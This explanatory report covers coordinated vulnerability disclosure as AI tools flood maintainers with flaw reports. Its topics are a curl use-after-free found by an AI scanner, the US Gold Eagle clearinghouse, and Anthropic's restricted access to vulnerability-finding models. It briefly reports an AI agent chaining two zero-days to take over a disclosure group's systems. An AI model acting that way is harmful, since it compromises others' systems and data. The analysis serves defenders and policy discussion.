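# Government-led and industry-led coordination in securing critical software against AI-discovered vulnerabilities

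## How a software flaw gets from discovery to an installed fix

A vulnerability is a flaw in software that an attacker could use to break its security. Coordinated vulnerability disclosure is the practice of first telling the people who can fix a flaw and publishing the details later. For decades, people following this practice expected a modest number of reports. A researcher found a flaw by hand, wrote to the developers and gave them time to fix it. AI models now find flaws faster than people can check, report and fix them, and during 2026 the US government and several groups of companies have set up systems to manage the flow of reports.

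Most of the concern is about critical software. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology defined the term for a 2021 executive order by what a program does. Software is critical if, for example, it or a component it directly depends on runs with elevated privileges or controls access to data or industrial equipment. A small library can therefore be critical because of the products that contain it. "Critical" is also the highest severity rating for an individual flaw. The two uses are independent, and most flaws in critical software are minor.

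The customs for disclosing software flaws are much older than the AI models that now find them. In November 1988 the Morris worm, a self-spreading program, disrupted thousands of computers on the early internet. The US defence research agency DARPA responded by funding the CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University, which received reports of flaws and contacted vendors about them. In 1999 MITRE, a non-profit that runs research centres for the US government, started the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) list. A CVE record gives a known vulnerability a public identifier and a short description, so that people can tell whether they are discussing the same flaw. Fixed deadlines grew out of frustration with vendors who did not act on reports. Google's Project Zero, a research team founded in 2014, made 90 days the best-known limit, after which the team would publish the flaw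 whether or not a fix existed.

### One flaw in curl, from discovery to publication

curl is a program for transferring data over the internet, and libcurl is the library form of it that other programs build in. The code is open source, so anyone may read and reuse it. Its maintainers, the people responsible for the project, work partly as volunteers. There are perhaps thirty billion installations, by the estimate that lead developer Daniel Stenberg repeated in *curl up 2026 summary* (2026).

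In 2026 Luna Tong, who works at Anthropic, found a serious flaw in curl with the company's OSS Scanner, a service that searches important open-source code for vulnerabilities. *A UAF turned RCE* (Stenberg, 2026) describes it as a use-after-free, meaning that the program kept using memory it had already given up. A hostile server receiving an upload could fill that memory with its own data. Tong also wrote an exploit, which is code that makes use of a vulnerability, and used it to run commands on the uploading machine. The Hacker News, in *curl Patches HTTP/2 Upload Flaw After PoC Demonstrates Client-Side Code Execution* (2026), reported that every curl release since February 2025 had contained the flaw, but knew of no attacks that used it. Somebody else could have found the flaw during those twenty or so months, and a criminal would have had no reason to tell the maintainers.

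After discovering a flaw, the finder reports it privately. curl receives these reports through HackerOne, a commercial platform, where only the reporter and curl's security team can read them while the team works on them. In 2025 someone on the team usually answered within the hour, Stenberg wrote in *From suspicion to published curl CVE* (2025). Finders elsewhere may get no answer. Christopher Robinson, chief security architect at the Open Source Security Foundation, an industry body, told Infosecurity Magazine that between 16% and 40% of open-source projects are abandoned or retired but still in use. Commercial vendors sometimes ignore reports too. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) will contact a vendor on a finder's behalf. If the vendor doesn't respond or refuses a reasonable timetable, CISA may disclose the flaw as early as 45 days after first trying to make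 contact, even without a fix, under its *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Program*.

The maintainers then triage the report, checking whether it is real, how serious the flaw is and whether they already know of it. At curl this takes anything from hours to several days and usually involves several people. Most reports turn out not to describe a security problem, but Tong's did, and the team rated it High, the second-highest of curl's four severity levels. They did not rate it Critical because an attacker would need the victim to upload a file of about the right size to the hostile server, and would need to know the exact build and memory layout of the victim's copy. Most attempts would probably just crash the program. Rating a flaw too low leaves users exposed for longer, and rating it too high makes thousands of organisations rush to fix something that could have waited.

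The same team writes the fix with the reporter. curl's testing system works only on public code, so the team must publish a fix before the system can test it, and a skilled reader can sometimes infer the flaw from the fix. Under the 2025 procedure, the maintainers added fixes for Low and Medium flaws to the public code early, without mentioning security, and held back fixes for more serious flaws until about 48 hours before a release.

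Until that release the flaw is under embargo, the agreed period in which a reported flaw stays secret so that developers can fix it. On 7 October 2026 Stenberg announced a High-severity flaw in *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities* and said the details would follow a week later, in a release brought forward because of the flaw. The mailing list for distributors of open-source operating systems and curl's paying support customers would get the fix before the release.

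An embargo protects users only while no attacker knows of the flaw. A leak or a second discovery can end that protection. The security company AISLE reported a flaw to the maintainers of OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, on 6 January 2026, and an Anthropic researcher independently reported the same flaw to them 63 days later. An attacker with similar tools could have found it in the same weeks and kept it secret.

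On 14 October, the maintainers released curl 8.23.0 with the corrected code, an advisory listing the affected versions, and the CVE record for the flaw, CVE-2026-92392. They could assign the identifier themselves because curl is a CVE Numbering Authority, an organisation permitted to number flaws in its own products. They published 24 vulnerabilities that day, 23 of them rated Low. Tong's write-up and the materials for reproducing the attack also became public, so attackers could read all of this as easily as defenders. France's government response team passed the advisories on within the day, in CERT-FR's *Multiples vulnérabilités dans Curl* (2026).

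### Rebuilding and installing

The release did not by itself change any installed copy of curl. Downstream organisations, whose products or systems use code from the original (upstream) project, have to rebuild their own software with the fix. Many stay on an older version for stability and need a backport, which is a fix adapted to that version. curl's developers keep a long-term line for customers with support contracts. For this release they updated three older branches with 55 separate patches, according to Stenberg's *Daniel's week* of 16 October 2026. Debian, a volunteer-run operating system, prepared its own update for Debian 13. Debian 12 did not contain the flawed code, so it needed no update.

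Downstream organisations also judge urgency for themselves, and their judgements can differ widely. In June 2026 curl published CVE-2026-8932, a flaw that lets libcurl reuse a secure connection after the settings for it have changed. OSV's *CURL-CVE-2026-8932* gives the maintainers' rating as Low. Red Hat, which sells Linux to businesses, rated the flaw Important in its *CVE-2026-8932*. Debian's *CVE-2026-8932* listed it as a minor issue and showed the stable release as still vulnerable after the fix had reached the development version. A hospital running Red Hat's system would therefore have received different advice from one running Debian.

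Whoever operates a machine is responsible for installing the fix, but they can't always do it. In August 2026, IT staff at a large US power infrastructure company asked curl's developers to update a copy of libcurl that a vulnerability scanner had flagged on a Windows machine. Stenberg explained in a post called *There's a libcurl.dll in my system32* that he couldn't. Some application had installed the file, only the maker of that file could safely replace it, and a wrong replacement would most likely crash the application. He could only suggest finding out which application used it. The maintainers also seldom know who uses their code. Apple has included curl in macOS since 2001, but there have been only a few attempts at contact between the company and the project, and most of them failed.

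### What AI changed for maintainers

At first the problem was the quality of reports. During 2025 curl's maintainers received a growing number of AI-written reports describing flaws that did not exist. According to LWN, Stenberg tried requiring reporters to declare AI use on a form, then bans, then public shaming. Reporters stopped admitting to AI use after three or four submissions, and banned reporters could open new accounts. Many wanted the bug bounty, a payment for each valid report, and Stenberg announced in *The end of the curl bug-bounty* (2026) that it would stop on 31 January.

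The reports changed in character in March, and by April Stenberg (2026), in *High-Quality Chaos*, no longer considered worthless submissions a problem, although almost every report now showed signs of AI. The volume kept growing. In September 2025 curl had been getting three or four reports a week. Stenberg's *Daniel's week* of 24 October 2026 records about ten a day during an unusually bad week, some twenty times the earlier rate.

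Other large projects went through the same change:

- On the Linux kernel's security list, reports rose from two or three a week about two years earlier to between five and ten a day in early 2026. Willison (2026) quotes these figures from Willy Tarreau, a developer who works on the list. Tarreau added that most reports were now correct, that the team had brought in more maintainers, and that duplicates, which it had never seen before, had become a daily event.
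- OpenSSL's security inbox went from around nine reports and enquiries a month to roughly 70, the team told Infosecurity Magazine in August 2026. A single AI system, AISLE's, had found all twelve of the flaws that OpenSSL announced on 27 January, by the company's account in Schneier (2026), *AI Found Twelve New Vulnerabilities in OpenSSL*.

Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, complained in May that the private kernel list had become "almost entirely unmanageable" (Tom's Hardware, *Linus Torvalds says flood of duplicate AI-generated vulnerability reports have made Linux*). Researchers were running the same tools on the same code, and because the list was private, they could not see that others had already reported the same bugs. According to new kernel documentation, most reports to the security team concerned ordinary bugs. Torvalds asked people who found a bug with AI to send a patch as well,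 and warned that "the chances are somebody else found it too" (Slashdot, *Linus Torvalds*, 2026). If he is right, keeping reports secret is less useful than it used to be, at least for flaws that common tools can find.

A correct report makes more work for a maintainer than a bad one, which is dismissed, because a correct report may need a fix, an advisory, a CVE record and backports. Much of this work now goes into flaws that hardly matter. On 5 November 2026 Anthropic's OSS Scanner sent curl 45 supposed vulnerabilities in one automated email. Stenberg gave the maintainers' verdicts in *curl on OSS-Scanner*. Five were vulnerabilities, all of Low severity. Another 36 were ordinary bugs, three were not bugs, and one was so wrong that the suggested change would have introduced the flaw it warned about. An earlier scan with Anthropic's Mythos model had produced five findings marked as confirmed,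 but after some hours of work Stenberg and the rest of the team were left with one, also of Low severity. The number of AI findings is therefore a poor measure of danger until someone has triaged them. The maintainers still cannot ignore the scanner, since Tong's flaw came from the same service.

curl's maintainers have responded by rationing their attention. They took no vulnerability reports at all in July 2026. On 26 October they gave up the embargo for most flaws: finders must now post Low and Medium reports in the project's public issue tracker, and only High and Critical ones stay private. Stenberg (2026), in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open*, attributed the change entirely to the flood of reports. He hoped that outsiders would share the work of assessment and that distributors would learn of fixes sooner. Researchers already ran each batch of published fixes through AI models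 to look for omissions, and in public they could do so before a release. The cost is that attackers also get a longer look at flaws that users have not yet patched, which he conceded. More than 90% of submissions over the last few years had ranked below High, so the policy exposes a great many flaws but few dangerous ones, provided that the ratings are right.

### What a coordinator can do

A coordinator is a body that stands between finders, maintainers and users. It can relieve maintainers of several tasks:

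- Avoiding duplicate scanning. Finders who share their results, or at least say which code they have searched, need not spend money on finding the same flaw twice. Akrites, a hub that the Linux Foundation announced in June 2026, had received thousands of reports within two months and estimated that 30% of them were duplicates, according to Infosecurity Magazine.
- Triage. The coordinator's staff can reproduce a flaw and merge duplicate reports before a maintainer sees anything. CISA compares each new report with those it already holds.
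- Notification. Somebody has to find the right people upstream and downstream, tell them at the same time and hold them to an embargo.
- Setting priorities. With more valid reports than people to handle them, somebody has to decide which flaws and whose systems come first.
- Distributing fixes. This can mean writing patches and backports, or delaying publication so that users have time to install them. Akrites requires finders who want its help to submit a patch with the report.

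A clearinghouse is a central body that collects vulnerability reports, removes duplicates, prioritizes the rest and passes them on. Gold Eagle, which the US government launched in July 2026, is meant to be one.

Coordination is government-led when a public body sets the rules, runs or commissions the system and decides the priorities, whether participation is voluntary or compulsory. It is industry-led when companies or foundations set the rules, pay for the system and decide who takes part. Anthropic's Project Glasswing, which gives selected organisations access to a powerful model for finding flaws, is industry-led.

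Few working systems are entirely government-led or industry-led. Akrites is an industry project, but its platform builds on VINCE, a system for handling vulnerability reports that Carnegie Mellon University built and CISA sponsors. Gold Eagle is a government programme with private partners. In the curl case, an employee of an AI company found the flaw, a commercial platform held the report, and an open-source team wrote the fix and assigned the flaw a number under the CVE programme, which depends on US government money. A French public agency then helped to spread the warning. Calling such an arrangement public or private explains very little, so a comparison has to cover who runs each task, who pays for it and who makes the decisions.

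## The US government's clearinghouse, Gold Eagle

Gold Eagle is the US government's clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities that people find with AI. President Donald Trump ordered its creation in June 2026, and the White House announced it on 14 July. The Treasury Department leads it, although CISA handles the government's existing work on vulnerability disclosure. Companies take part voluntarily. Officials have described its purpose at some length, but they have published little about how it works and, it seems, no results.

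### The mandate

Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), on 2 June, and the Federal Register published it three days later. Section 2(d) gave the Secretary of the Treasury 30 days, until 2 July, to form "an AI cybersecurity clearinghouse". The Secretary had to consult the National Cyber Director, who advises the president on cyber policy; the Secretary of War (the administration's title for the Secretary of Defense), acting through the director of the National Security Agency; and the Secretary of Homeland Security, acting through the director of CISA. The clearinghouse was to work "in voluntary collaboration" with the AI industry and operators of critical infrastructure.

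Its duties under section 2(d) are to:

- coordinate and "deconflict" scanning for vulnerabilities, so that teams do not duplicate one another's searches
- discover vulnerabilities, which means looking for flaws as well as waiting for reports
- validate them, by checking that each supposed flaw is real
- coordinate and prioritize remediation, meaning the work of fixing flaws or limiting the damage they can do
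- coordinate and prioritize the distribution of patches to the people who need them.

Section 2(d) does not require companies to report flaws, fix them or say what they are scanning. It also provides no funding. Agencies must carry out the order "subject to the availability of appropriations", so they have to pay for the clearinghouse from funds that Congress has already granted. Other parts of section 2 cover binding directives to federal agencies, help for small operators such as rural hospitals, a search for existing grant money and the hiring of cybersecurity specialists, but none sets aside funds or staff for the clearinghouse. The order creates no rights enforceable in court, so a finder whose report the clearinghouse ignored could not sue under it.

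### The July launch and the August fact sheet

The announcement came twelve days after the deadline. Officials said the clearinghouse was already operating, so Treasury may well have formed it on time. According to the White House (2026), open-source partners and critical infrastructure companies had built the system using the government's existing authorities and resources, and it had begun to take in and prioritize vulnerabilities. The statement contained no figures or company names.

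Suzanne Smalley's *Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities*, in The Record, covers a press call with officials. A senior White House official said that engineers from industry and government were working as one team to triage, prioritize and fix flaws, and that closed AI models such as Anthropic's Mythos would help find them. The administrators were still building a way to tell the people concerned about vulnerabilities without leaks. The official also said that the effort depended on the 2015 law that protects companies that share cybersecurity information.

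The administration had not specified which agency would oversee daily operations, how it would protect sensitive data or how Gold Eagle would fit with CISA's existing programmes, according to SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026).

CISA partly answered the last of these questions in a fact sheet on 14 August. It described Gold Eagle as software for the "ingestion, validation, and deduplication of AI-enabled vulnerability reporting", as quoted by Cybersecurity Dive. Reports that meet the requirements for coordinated disclosure then open cases in VINCE, the platform CISA was already using, according to *CISA Unveils Gold Eagle for AI Vulnerability Reporting* (Jamison, 2026). CISA said it intended the clearinghouse to add to private and community efforts, not to replace them. CISA guidance quoted by the law firm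 Wiley Rein in *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* (2026) told people with "traditional" reports to keep using VINCE.

Gold Eagle, as CISA described it, is narrower than the body Trump's order called for. The order wanted a body that would organize the scanning of the nation's software and make sure patches reached the people who install them. CISA's version is a tool that sorts vulnerability reports before they enter the agency's own disclosure programme, and it is also meant to get validated information to vendors, operators and federal agencies sooner. The wider duties still stand, but officials have explained much less about how anyone is carrying them out.

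### Gold Eagle, VINCE and VINCE-NT

Press accounts often run three systems together:

| System | What it is | Who runs it | In use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gold Eagle | A clearinghouse, with software for sorting AI-assisted reports in bulk | Treasury leads; CISA and the Department of War help to manage it | Since July 2026 |
| VINCE | A platform on which coordinators, finders and vendors handle a case together | The CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University, with CISA's sponsorship | Since 2020; still open for reports to the Center |
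| VINCE-NT | CISA's successor to VINCE | CISA | Since 17 September 2026; the only channel for reports to CISA after 17 November |

Cybersecurity Dive's launch report called VINCE the core of Gold Eagle. The Record and CyberScoop's *White House details 'Gold Eagle' clearinghouse for AI cyber threats* referred to a platform called "VINTS", which CyberScoop described as newly developed. Both outlets gave its full name as the Vulnerability Information and Coordination Environment, which is VINCE's full name, so "VINTS" is probably a mishearing from the press call.

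Accounts also differ on whether Gold Eagle or VINCE handles reports first. Paul Ruggiero of Carnegie Mellon's federally funded Software Engineering Institute told Cybersecurity Dive that VINCE would take in reports at "AI-scale", sort them with automation and AI, and deliver them to the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), which is part of the institute. In CISA's account, Gold Eagle sorts the reports and VINCE receives those that remain. The institute helped build the intake part of Gold Eagle, so the two accounts may describe the same software under different names.

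VINCE-NT is a separate change that concerns control of the platform more than AI. CISA now sponsors, hosts and manages the system itself, according to *New CISA-hosted VINCE-NT system revealed for coordinated vulnerability disclosure* (French, 2026). CISA promised clearer reporting fields, better triage and more automation in publishing advisories. Advisories will also follow standard formats more closely, so other organisations' software can read them more easily. Active cases were to move to the new platform over several weeks. Inactive cases stay on the old one, according to *CISA Upgrades Vulnerability Reporting Platform with More Automation* (Poireault, 2026).

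The November deadline did not require anyone to report a flaw. CERT/CC's *Vulnerability Reporting Form* tells finders to use VINCE-NT if they expect CISA to act, and says they may still contact CERT/CC through the old portal. The public now has two places to report flaws instead of one, and a finder who uses the old portal may be mistaken about who is handling the report. CISA manages all its own cases in VINCE-NT, so cases from Gold Eagle presumably open there too.

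### The path of a report

Suppose a bank runs an AI model over an open-source library and finds 200 suspected flaws. CISA's August description and the procedures CISA and CERT/CC already had give a fair idea of what should happen to those flaws, although some steps are guesswork.

Ideally, the bank would have asked the clearinghouse before it started. A clearinghouse that knows who is searching which code could have told the bank that someone had just searched the same library. The government does not seem to have published any procedure for asking.

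CERT/CC's ordinary intake form suits a person reporting one discovery. The finder names the product and version, describes the flaw and the conditions for an attack, and may attach one file of up to 10 megabytes. A form can cover several flaws if they affect the same product. It would work poorly for two hundred machine-written findings, and CISA offers Gold Eagle as an additional channel for reporting at that scale.

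The findings then need validation, which for a software flaw usually means building the affected version and running a test that triggers the fault. CISA has software to help with this, and the White House official spoke of engineers doing triage, but it is unclear how much of the checking a person does before a report moves on.

After that the clearinghouse removes duplicates. *Insights into the CVD Process* (Bean, 2026) describes how analysts at Idaho National Laboratory, a federal research centre that supports CISA's disclosure work, did this shortly before Gold Eagle existed. They looked for existing CVE records, searched old cases and publications, then catalogued the finding and opened a case. Gold Eagle is meant to do the same for far larger batches. But it can only recognize a duplicate of something it has already seen. If another finder has privately reported one of the bank's flaws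 to the library's maintainers, the clearinghouse will treat it as new and the maintainers will get it twice.

Somebody must then decide which of the remaining flaws to handle first. Nick Andersen, the acting director of CISA, called for "ruthless prioritization" at the Black Hat security conference in August. One consideration, according to the July briefing, was that engineers should handle flaws in a way that reduced the risk to companies that had to absorb the fixes. The government doesn't appear to have published the criteria or said who settles disagreements between, for example, Treasury and CISA.

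The clearinghouse then hands the selected reports to disclosure staff, though not every real flaw needs a coordinator. CERT/CC has published the conditions it weighs before accepting a case. They include a vendor that has stopped answering (typically for about two weeks), a flaw that affects several vendors, and the possibility of damage across a whole country. A minor flaw in one well-run project would meet none of these. CISA's threshold may differ, but if it is similar, most of the bank's 200 findings would go back to the bank or straight to the maintainers.

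A case manager brings the finder and the vendor of an accepted case together on the platform. They assess the flaw, and the vendor or maintainers prepare a fix. CISA tries to inform everyone concerned at the same time and to give affected users time to protect themselves before it publishes an advisory and a CVE record. It can assign the CVE identifier itself if nobody else is responsible for the product.

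Notifying operators is harder. A power company would like to hear about a flaw before a patch exists, because it might be able to disconnect the affected system or watch it more closely. But everyone who receives an early warning can leak it, and there may be thousands of operators. Officials were still building the system for distributing these warnings in July, and it is unclear whether they have finished it.

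At no point can the clearinghouse order the maintainers to write a patch or the power company to install it.

### No published results

By early December 2026 the government did not appear to have published how many reports Gold Eagle had received, how many proved to be real, or how many flaws had been fixed as a result. There also seemed to be no public list of participants, budget or staff count. Anthropic has said that it would take part. In July the law firm Paul Hastings could not tell which private companies were involved (*White House Launches Gold Eagle AI Driven Cybersecurity Vulnerability Clearinghouse*).

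Some of this secrecy has a reason, since attackers could use a list of products with open cases to choose targets. Publishing totals would not carry that risk, and the industry hub Akrites has released rough ones. Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security and has worked on vulnerability disclosure for many years, urged the government in August to record a baseline immediately, "or nobody will ever know if this helped". Until the government publishes a baseline, the only evidence that Gold Eagle works is officials' word that it was receiving and prioritizing reports in July.

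The people in charge may also be changing. In late November the White House said it was reorganizing its cybersecurity policy and operations after a leadership shake-up, according to Federal News Network's *Treasury FinCEN systems latest to be hit by cyber incident* (2026).

### Whether the government needed a new clearinghouse

Alex Stamos, chief security officer of Corridor, a company that secures AI-written code, told Cybersecurity Dive that there was "no need for the government to step in here" because the private sector was doing a great job. Stamos said that Congress had given CISA the job of making people aware of vulnerabilities, but that the Trump administration had hollowed out the agency, ended an important collaboration mechanism and frozen many of its partnerships with infrastructure operators. He recommended restaffing CISA and rebuilding those relationships. Noah Ringler, who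 formerly led AI policy at the Department of Homeland Security, also saw no clear reason for a separate clearinghouse when the government could give existing structures more resources.

Private hubs cover the software their members care about, and a small water utility may belong to none of them. Bob Costello, formerly CISA's chief information officer, argued in GovCIO Media & Research's *Gold Eagle Aims to Bring 'Machine Speed' to Cyber Defense* that shared findings could help local governments and other small operators that lack the means to find and assess flaws themselves. The government also knows things companies don't, such as which industries foreign intelligence services are targeting, and that knowledge should influence which flaws people fix first.

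Both replies are good arguments for a public coordinator, but weaker arguments for creating a new one under Treasury. A fully staffed CISA could do the same work, so Stamos's criticism still applies to the decision to create a new coordinator. The government has since moved partway towards his position by putting VINCE-NT under CISA's direct management, but he was asking for staff, which cost more than a platform.

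### Scanning and validation

Moussouris doubted that the clearinghouse could do much about duplicate scanning. "Deconfliction only works on the people inside the tent," she said, and researchers around the world would keep scanning whatever they liked and writing directly to maintainers. She thought it more realistic for US government agencies to stop duplicating one another's scans. Her objection is hard to answer because the order is voluntary. Still, a few AI companies and their largest customers probably do much of the expensive scanning, and a clearinghouse that included them could save money even if others stayed out.

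Dan Lorenc, chief executive of the software security company Chainguard, called the concern about validation "probably a bit outdated", saying organisations had become much better at separating real flaws from AI-generated nonsense. Chainguard set up Athena, a private hub for open-source flaws, so he has an interest in how the work is divided. The experience of curl's maintainers supports his view only in part. Most of the findings Anthropic's scanner sent them in November were real faults, but few were vulnerabilities, and the maintainers had to sort them. Moussouris expected the clearinghouse to be valuable if it did that sorting before reports reached maintainers.

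Lorenc saw more use for the government at the other end of the process, in telling people about a vulnerability and what they can do about it. Cybersecurity Dive found more support among experts for this role than for any other. An operator that cannot patch its industrial equipment needs advice on how to shield it. Users sometimes write fixes for old versions that the maintainers have abandoned, but other users of those versions may never hear about them. A government body could share both kinds of information without first deciding who scans what. Someone would still have to write the patch, and the operator would need staff to install it.

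### Too few analysts

Moussouris said CERT/CC "is not currently funded with enough analysts to handle a program of this size". She warned that without more money, reports could wait weeks or months. CERT/CC's *General Policy Questions* stated a standard of responding within three days.

The institute plans to respond with automation, using software and AI to analyse and prioritize reports before they reach an analyst. That should help with sorting, but less with the rest of a case, in which a person may have to find the right contact at a vendor, persuade several companies to agree on a date and calm a finder who wants to publish. If the software works well, it could even make the shortage worse, because more valid reports would reach the stage that needs people.

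Lorenc expected that few finders would go to the clearinghouse first, and that they would turn to it when they knew a flaw needed national coordination. This would keep the number of cases down, but the cases that did arrive would take a lot of work.

CISA's case managers have handled its cases through VINCE-NT since September, so any shortage is now partly CISA's own. Without staff numbers for CISA's disclosure team or CERT/CC, outsiders cannot check whether Moussouris's fear has come true.

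### Treasury's lead

Experts also objected to Treasury being in charge. Moussouris argued that vulnerability coordination depends on trust, which researchers, maintainers and vendors had spent decades building with CERT/CC, and that they had working relationships with CISA. She said Treasury had "neither the coordination mission nor those relationships".

One argument for Treasury leading the clearinghouse is that large banks, its usual contacts, were among the first companies to use Mythos and already had many AI findings. CISA says it helps run the clearinghouse, and a finder whose report becomes a case will probably deal with disclosure staff. Treasury's lead may make no practical difference to that finder.

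Treasury's lead role could matter more when the clearinghouse sets priorities. In the launch statement, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent spoke of safeguarding financial institutions and the financial system. If the same few engineers are needed to fix flaws in banking software and hospital equipment, the hospital has reason to want someone other than the department responsible for banks to decide which comes first. The order requires the Treasury Secretary to consult the other agencies but doesn't give them a veto.

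Treasury includes the office that supervises national banks. *The catch in Trump's new bank cybersecurity hub* (Pape, 2026) reports a cybersecurity lawyer's warning that submitting vulnerabilities to Gold Eagle could expose a bank to regulators or lawsuits. Shane Barney, a former security chief at US Citizenship and Immigration Services, told GovCIO Media & Research that companies might hesitate to share a flaw that had no fix yet unless the government offered clearer protection. Treasury's closeness to the banks is the best argument for its lead, but it could also discourage some of them from reporting.

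### A central store of unfixed flaws

A clearinghouse has to keep a record of unfixed flaws to recognize duplicates. Anyone who stole that record would have a supply of working attacks. Moussouris called such a collection "a juicy target for adversaries", because one break-in could replace more than a thousand separate attacks on software projects and companies.

Attackers do target organisations of this kind. Around the start of October 2026, the Dutch Institute for Vulnerability Disclosure, which warns owners of vulnerable systems, disclosed a breach of its own systems. Paganini (2026) reported in *AI Agent Chains Zammad Zero-Days To Take Over DIVD Systems in Seconds* that an AI agent used two previously unknown flaws in Zammad, a helpdesk program, to take full control of a system within seconds, steal data and move on to other services.

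FinCEN, the Treasury bureau that collects banks' reports of suspicious transactions, took some systems offline and extended filing deadlines after a cyber incident in November, according to *US Treasury's FinCEN Disconnects Systems Following Cyber Incident* (Arghire, 2026). No known report links the incident to Gold Eagle, so it does not belong with this evidence.

Organizations outside government face this danger too. CERT/CC has held unfixed flaws for decades, and every private hub that removes duplicates must hold them. Dividing the flaws among several small stores would limit what a thief could take from any one of them, but two hubs could then hold the same flaw without anyone noticing, which is the duplication that a clearinghouse exists to prevent. Gold Eagle's store may stay small if most finders keep reporting to vendors first, although a high proportion of its flaws would then be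 serious.

An operator can reduce the risk by deleting technical details once the vendor has them, or by keeping only enough information to recognize a repeat report. The government does not seem to have said whether Gold Eagle does either. CISA advertised VINCE-NT as safer for people who report vulnerabilities and better at protecting sensitive data. SC Media asked CISA about the security improvements in September, but CISA had not replied by the time French published.

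## AI companies' restricted-access programmes

US officials said in July that closed AI models such as Anthropic's Mythos would help Gold Eagle find flaws. The companies that built those models decide who may use them. In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI gave chosen defenders models with strong hacking capabilities, while the public versions refuse much of the same work. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) explains that access is restricted because whatever helps a security team find and fix a flaw can also help an attacker exploit it. If defenders get the model first, they can repair some flaws before attackers have a comparable model.

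Giving defenders early access to an AI model only works if they can fix flaws, as well as find them, before others get access. It also lets a private company decide whose software is searched first and how long everyone else waits.

### Project Glasswing

Anthropic launched Project Glasswing on 7 April 2026 to give defenders access to Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model that was also the company's strongest at finding vulnerabilities. Anthropic's *Claude Project Glasswing* lists the launch partners as the technology companies Microsoft, Google, Apple and Amazon Web Services, the chip designers NVIDIA and Broadcom, the network equipment maker Cisco, the security firms Palo Alto Networks and CrowdStrike, the bank JPMorganChase, and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also received access. Tech Brew listed the Pentagon as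 an early member.

Anthropic promised up to $100 million in usage credits and $4 million in donations to open-source security organisations. The model costs $25 per million input tokens (short fragments of text) and $125 per million output tokens, so the full $100 million would buy 800 billion tokens of output. The credits cover searching code and drafting patches, but not paying volunteers to review the results. The donations might pay for that review, but they are a twenty-fifth the size of the credits. Three of the partners, Amazon, Google and Microsoft, also sell access to the model through their cloud services, which gave them a commercial interest in its success.

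Partners run the model on their own code. *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic's update of 22 May, reports that about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. Cloudflare, whose network carries traffic for many websites, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them high or critical. Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in version 150 of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found in version 148 with an older Claude model. Mozilla had an advantage over most finders because it owns the code and employs people who can change it.

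On 2 June Anthropic added about 150 organisations from more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing. Some came from industries that the first group had barely covered, including power, water, healthcare, communications and hardware. According to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), a successful attack on any member's code could be catastrophic. The company estimated that, for most members, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Each member also had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before using the model.

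In October, Anthropic merged Glasswing with its Cyber Verification Program, which had relaxed the safeguards on less capable Anthropic models for security professionals the company had vetted. The combined programme has three tiers, all of which include Mythos 5.1, a later version of the model. Glasswing's members move into the top tier, whose members Anthropic vets together with the US government, Reuters reported in *Anthropic Opens Its Most Powerful AI Models to More Security Teams* (Claims Journal, 2026).

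According to the same report, Glasswing partners had found at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities between April and July, and Anthropic's own scans of open-source code had found another 5,500 by October. More than 33,000 of these had so far been rated high or critical. The partner figure comes from a survey of a limited number of partners, and Anthropic thought the true impact was at least five times higher. Outsiders cannot check the survey or Anthropic's estimate.

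Anthropic aimed to do more than find flaws, and it did not claim to have met that aim. When it announced further help for infrastructure operators and open-source projects on 8 October, it wrote that "we haven't yet achieved a sufficient reduction in cyber risk" (Anthropic, 2026).

### Who may hear about a finding

Glasswing members first worked under confidentiality agreements. An Anthropic spokeswoman told the Wall Street Journal, in remarks quoted by Tech Brew, that the partners had asked for them. A company has good reason not to disclose that a new model has just found hundreds of vulnerabilities in its products, but the agreements also kept useful knowledge inside a small group. Financial regulators in several countries were following the programme, and The Next Web's *Project Glasswing partners can now share Mythos findings beyond the programme* reported that they had privately pressed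 for findings to be shared outside it.

In May, Anthropic changed the terms to let partners share findings with regulators, industry bodies and the public, provided they follow responsible disclosure norms, according to Quartz (2026). Nothing in the published accounts suggests that partners have to share. Anthropic itself promised at launch to share what it learned with the rest of the industry. A partner that wants an official fix for a flaw in somebody else's library has to tell the maintainers, but it can repair a flaw in its own systems without telling anyone, even if its competitors have made the same mistake.

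Anthropic follows a published policy for flaws that it finds itself. Under the version in force during 2026, it publishes a flaw 90 days after reporting it, or about 45 days after a patch if a patch comes within the 90 days. If Anthropic reported a flaw on 1 March and no fix appeared, it could publish on 30 May. If the maintainers released a patch on 1 April, the full details would follow in the middle of May, giving users about six weeks to install the patch.

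Patrick Garrity, a researcher at the security company VulnCheck, found Anthropic's disclosure policy confusing. In *Observations on Anthropic's Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger*, Garrity (2026) pointed out that Anthropic promised in one place to share details once a patch came out and in another to wait a further 45 days. The two promises are compatible if Anthropic means to announce the flaw first and wait 45 days before releasing the information an attacker would need, though it could have said so more plainly.

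The deadlines will be much shorter for flaws that Anthropic reports from 1 January 2027, at 30 days for high or critical flaws and 45 days for others. Anthropic will then wait 30 days after a patch before giving full technical details. Its *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) gives two reasons for the change: models can now help write fixes, and a flaw found by one model is increasingly likely to be found by another. Anthropic will also aim to bring in an outside coordinator if a maintainer doesn't answer within 15 days, half the previous wait.

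Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* allows a 14-day extension if the maintainer is making progress, and lets the company adjust a deadline when a fix is exceptionally complex. The target for flaws that attackers are already exploiting is seven days. The new deadlines do not cover AI findings that no person has reviewed, such as those from OSS Scanner, the service that sent curl 45 supposed vulnerabilities in one email.

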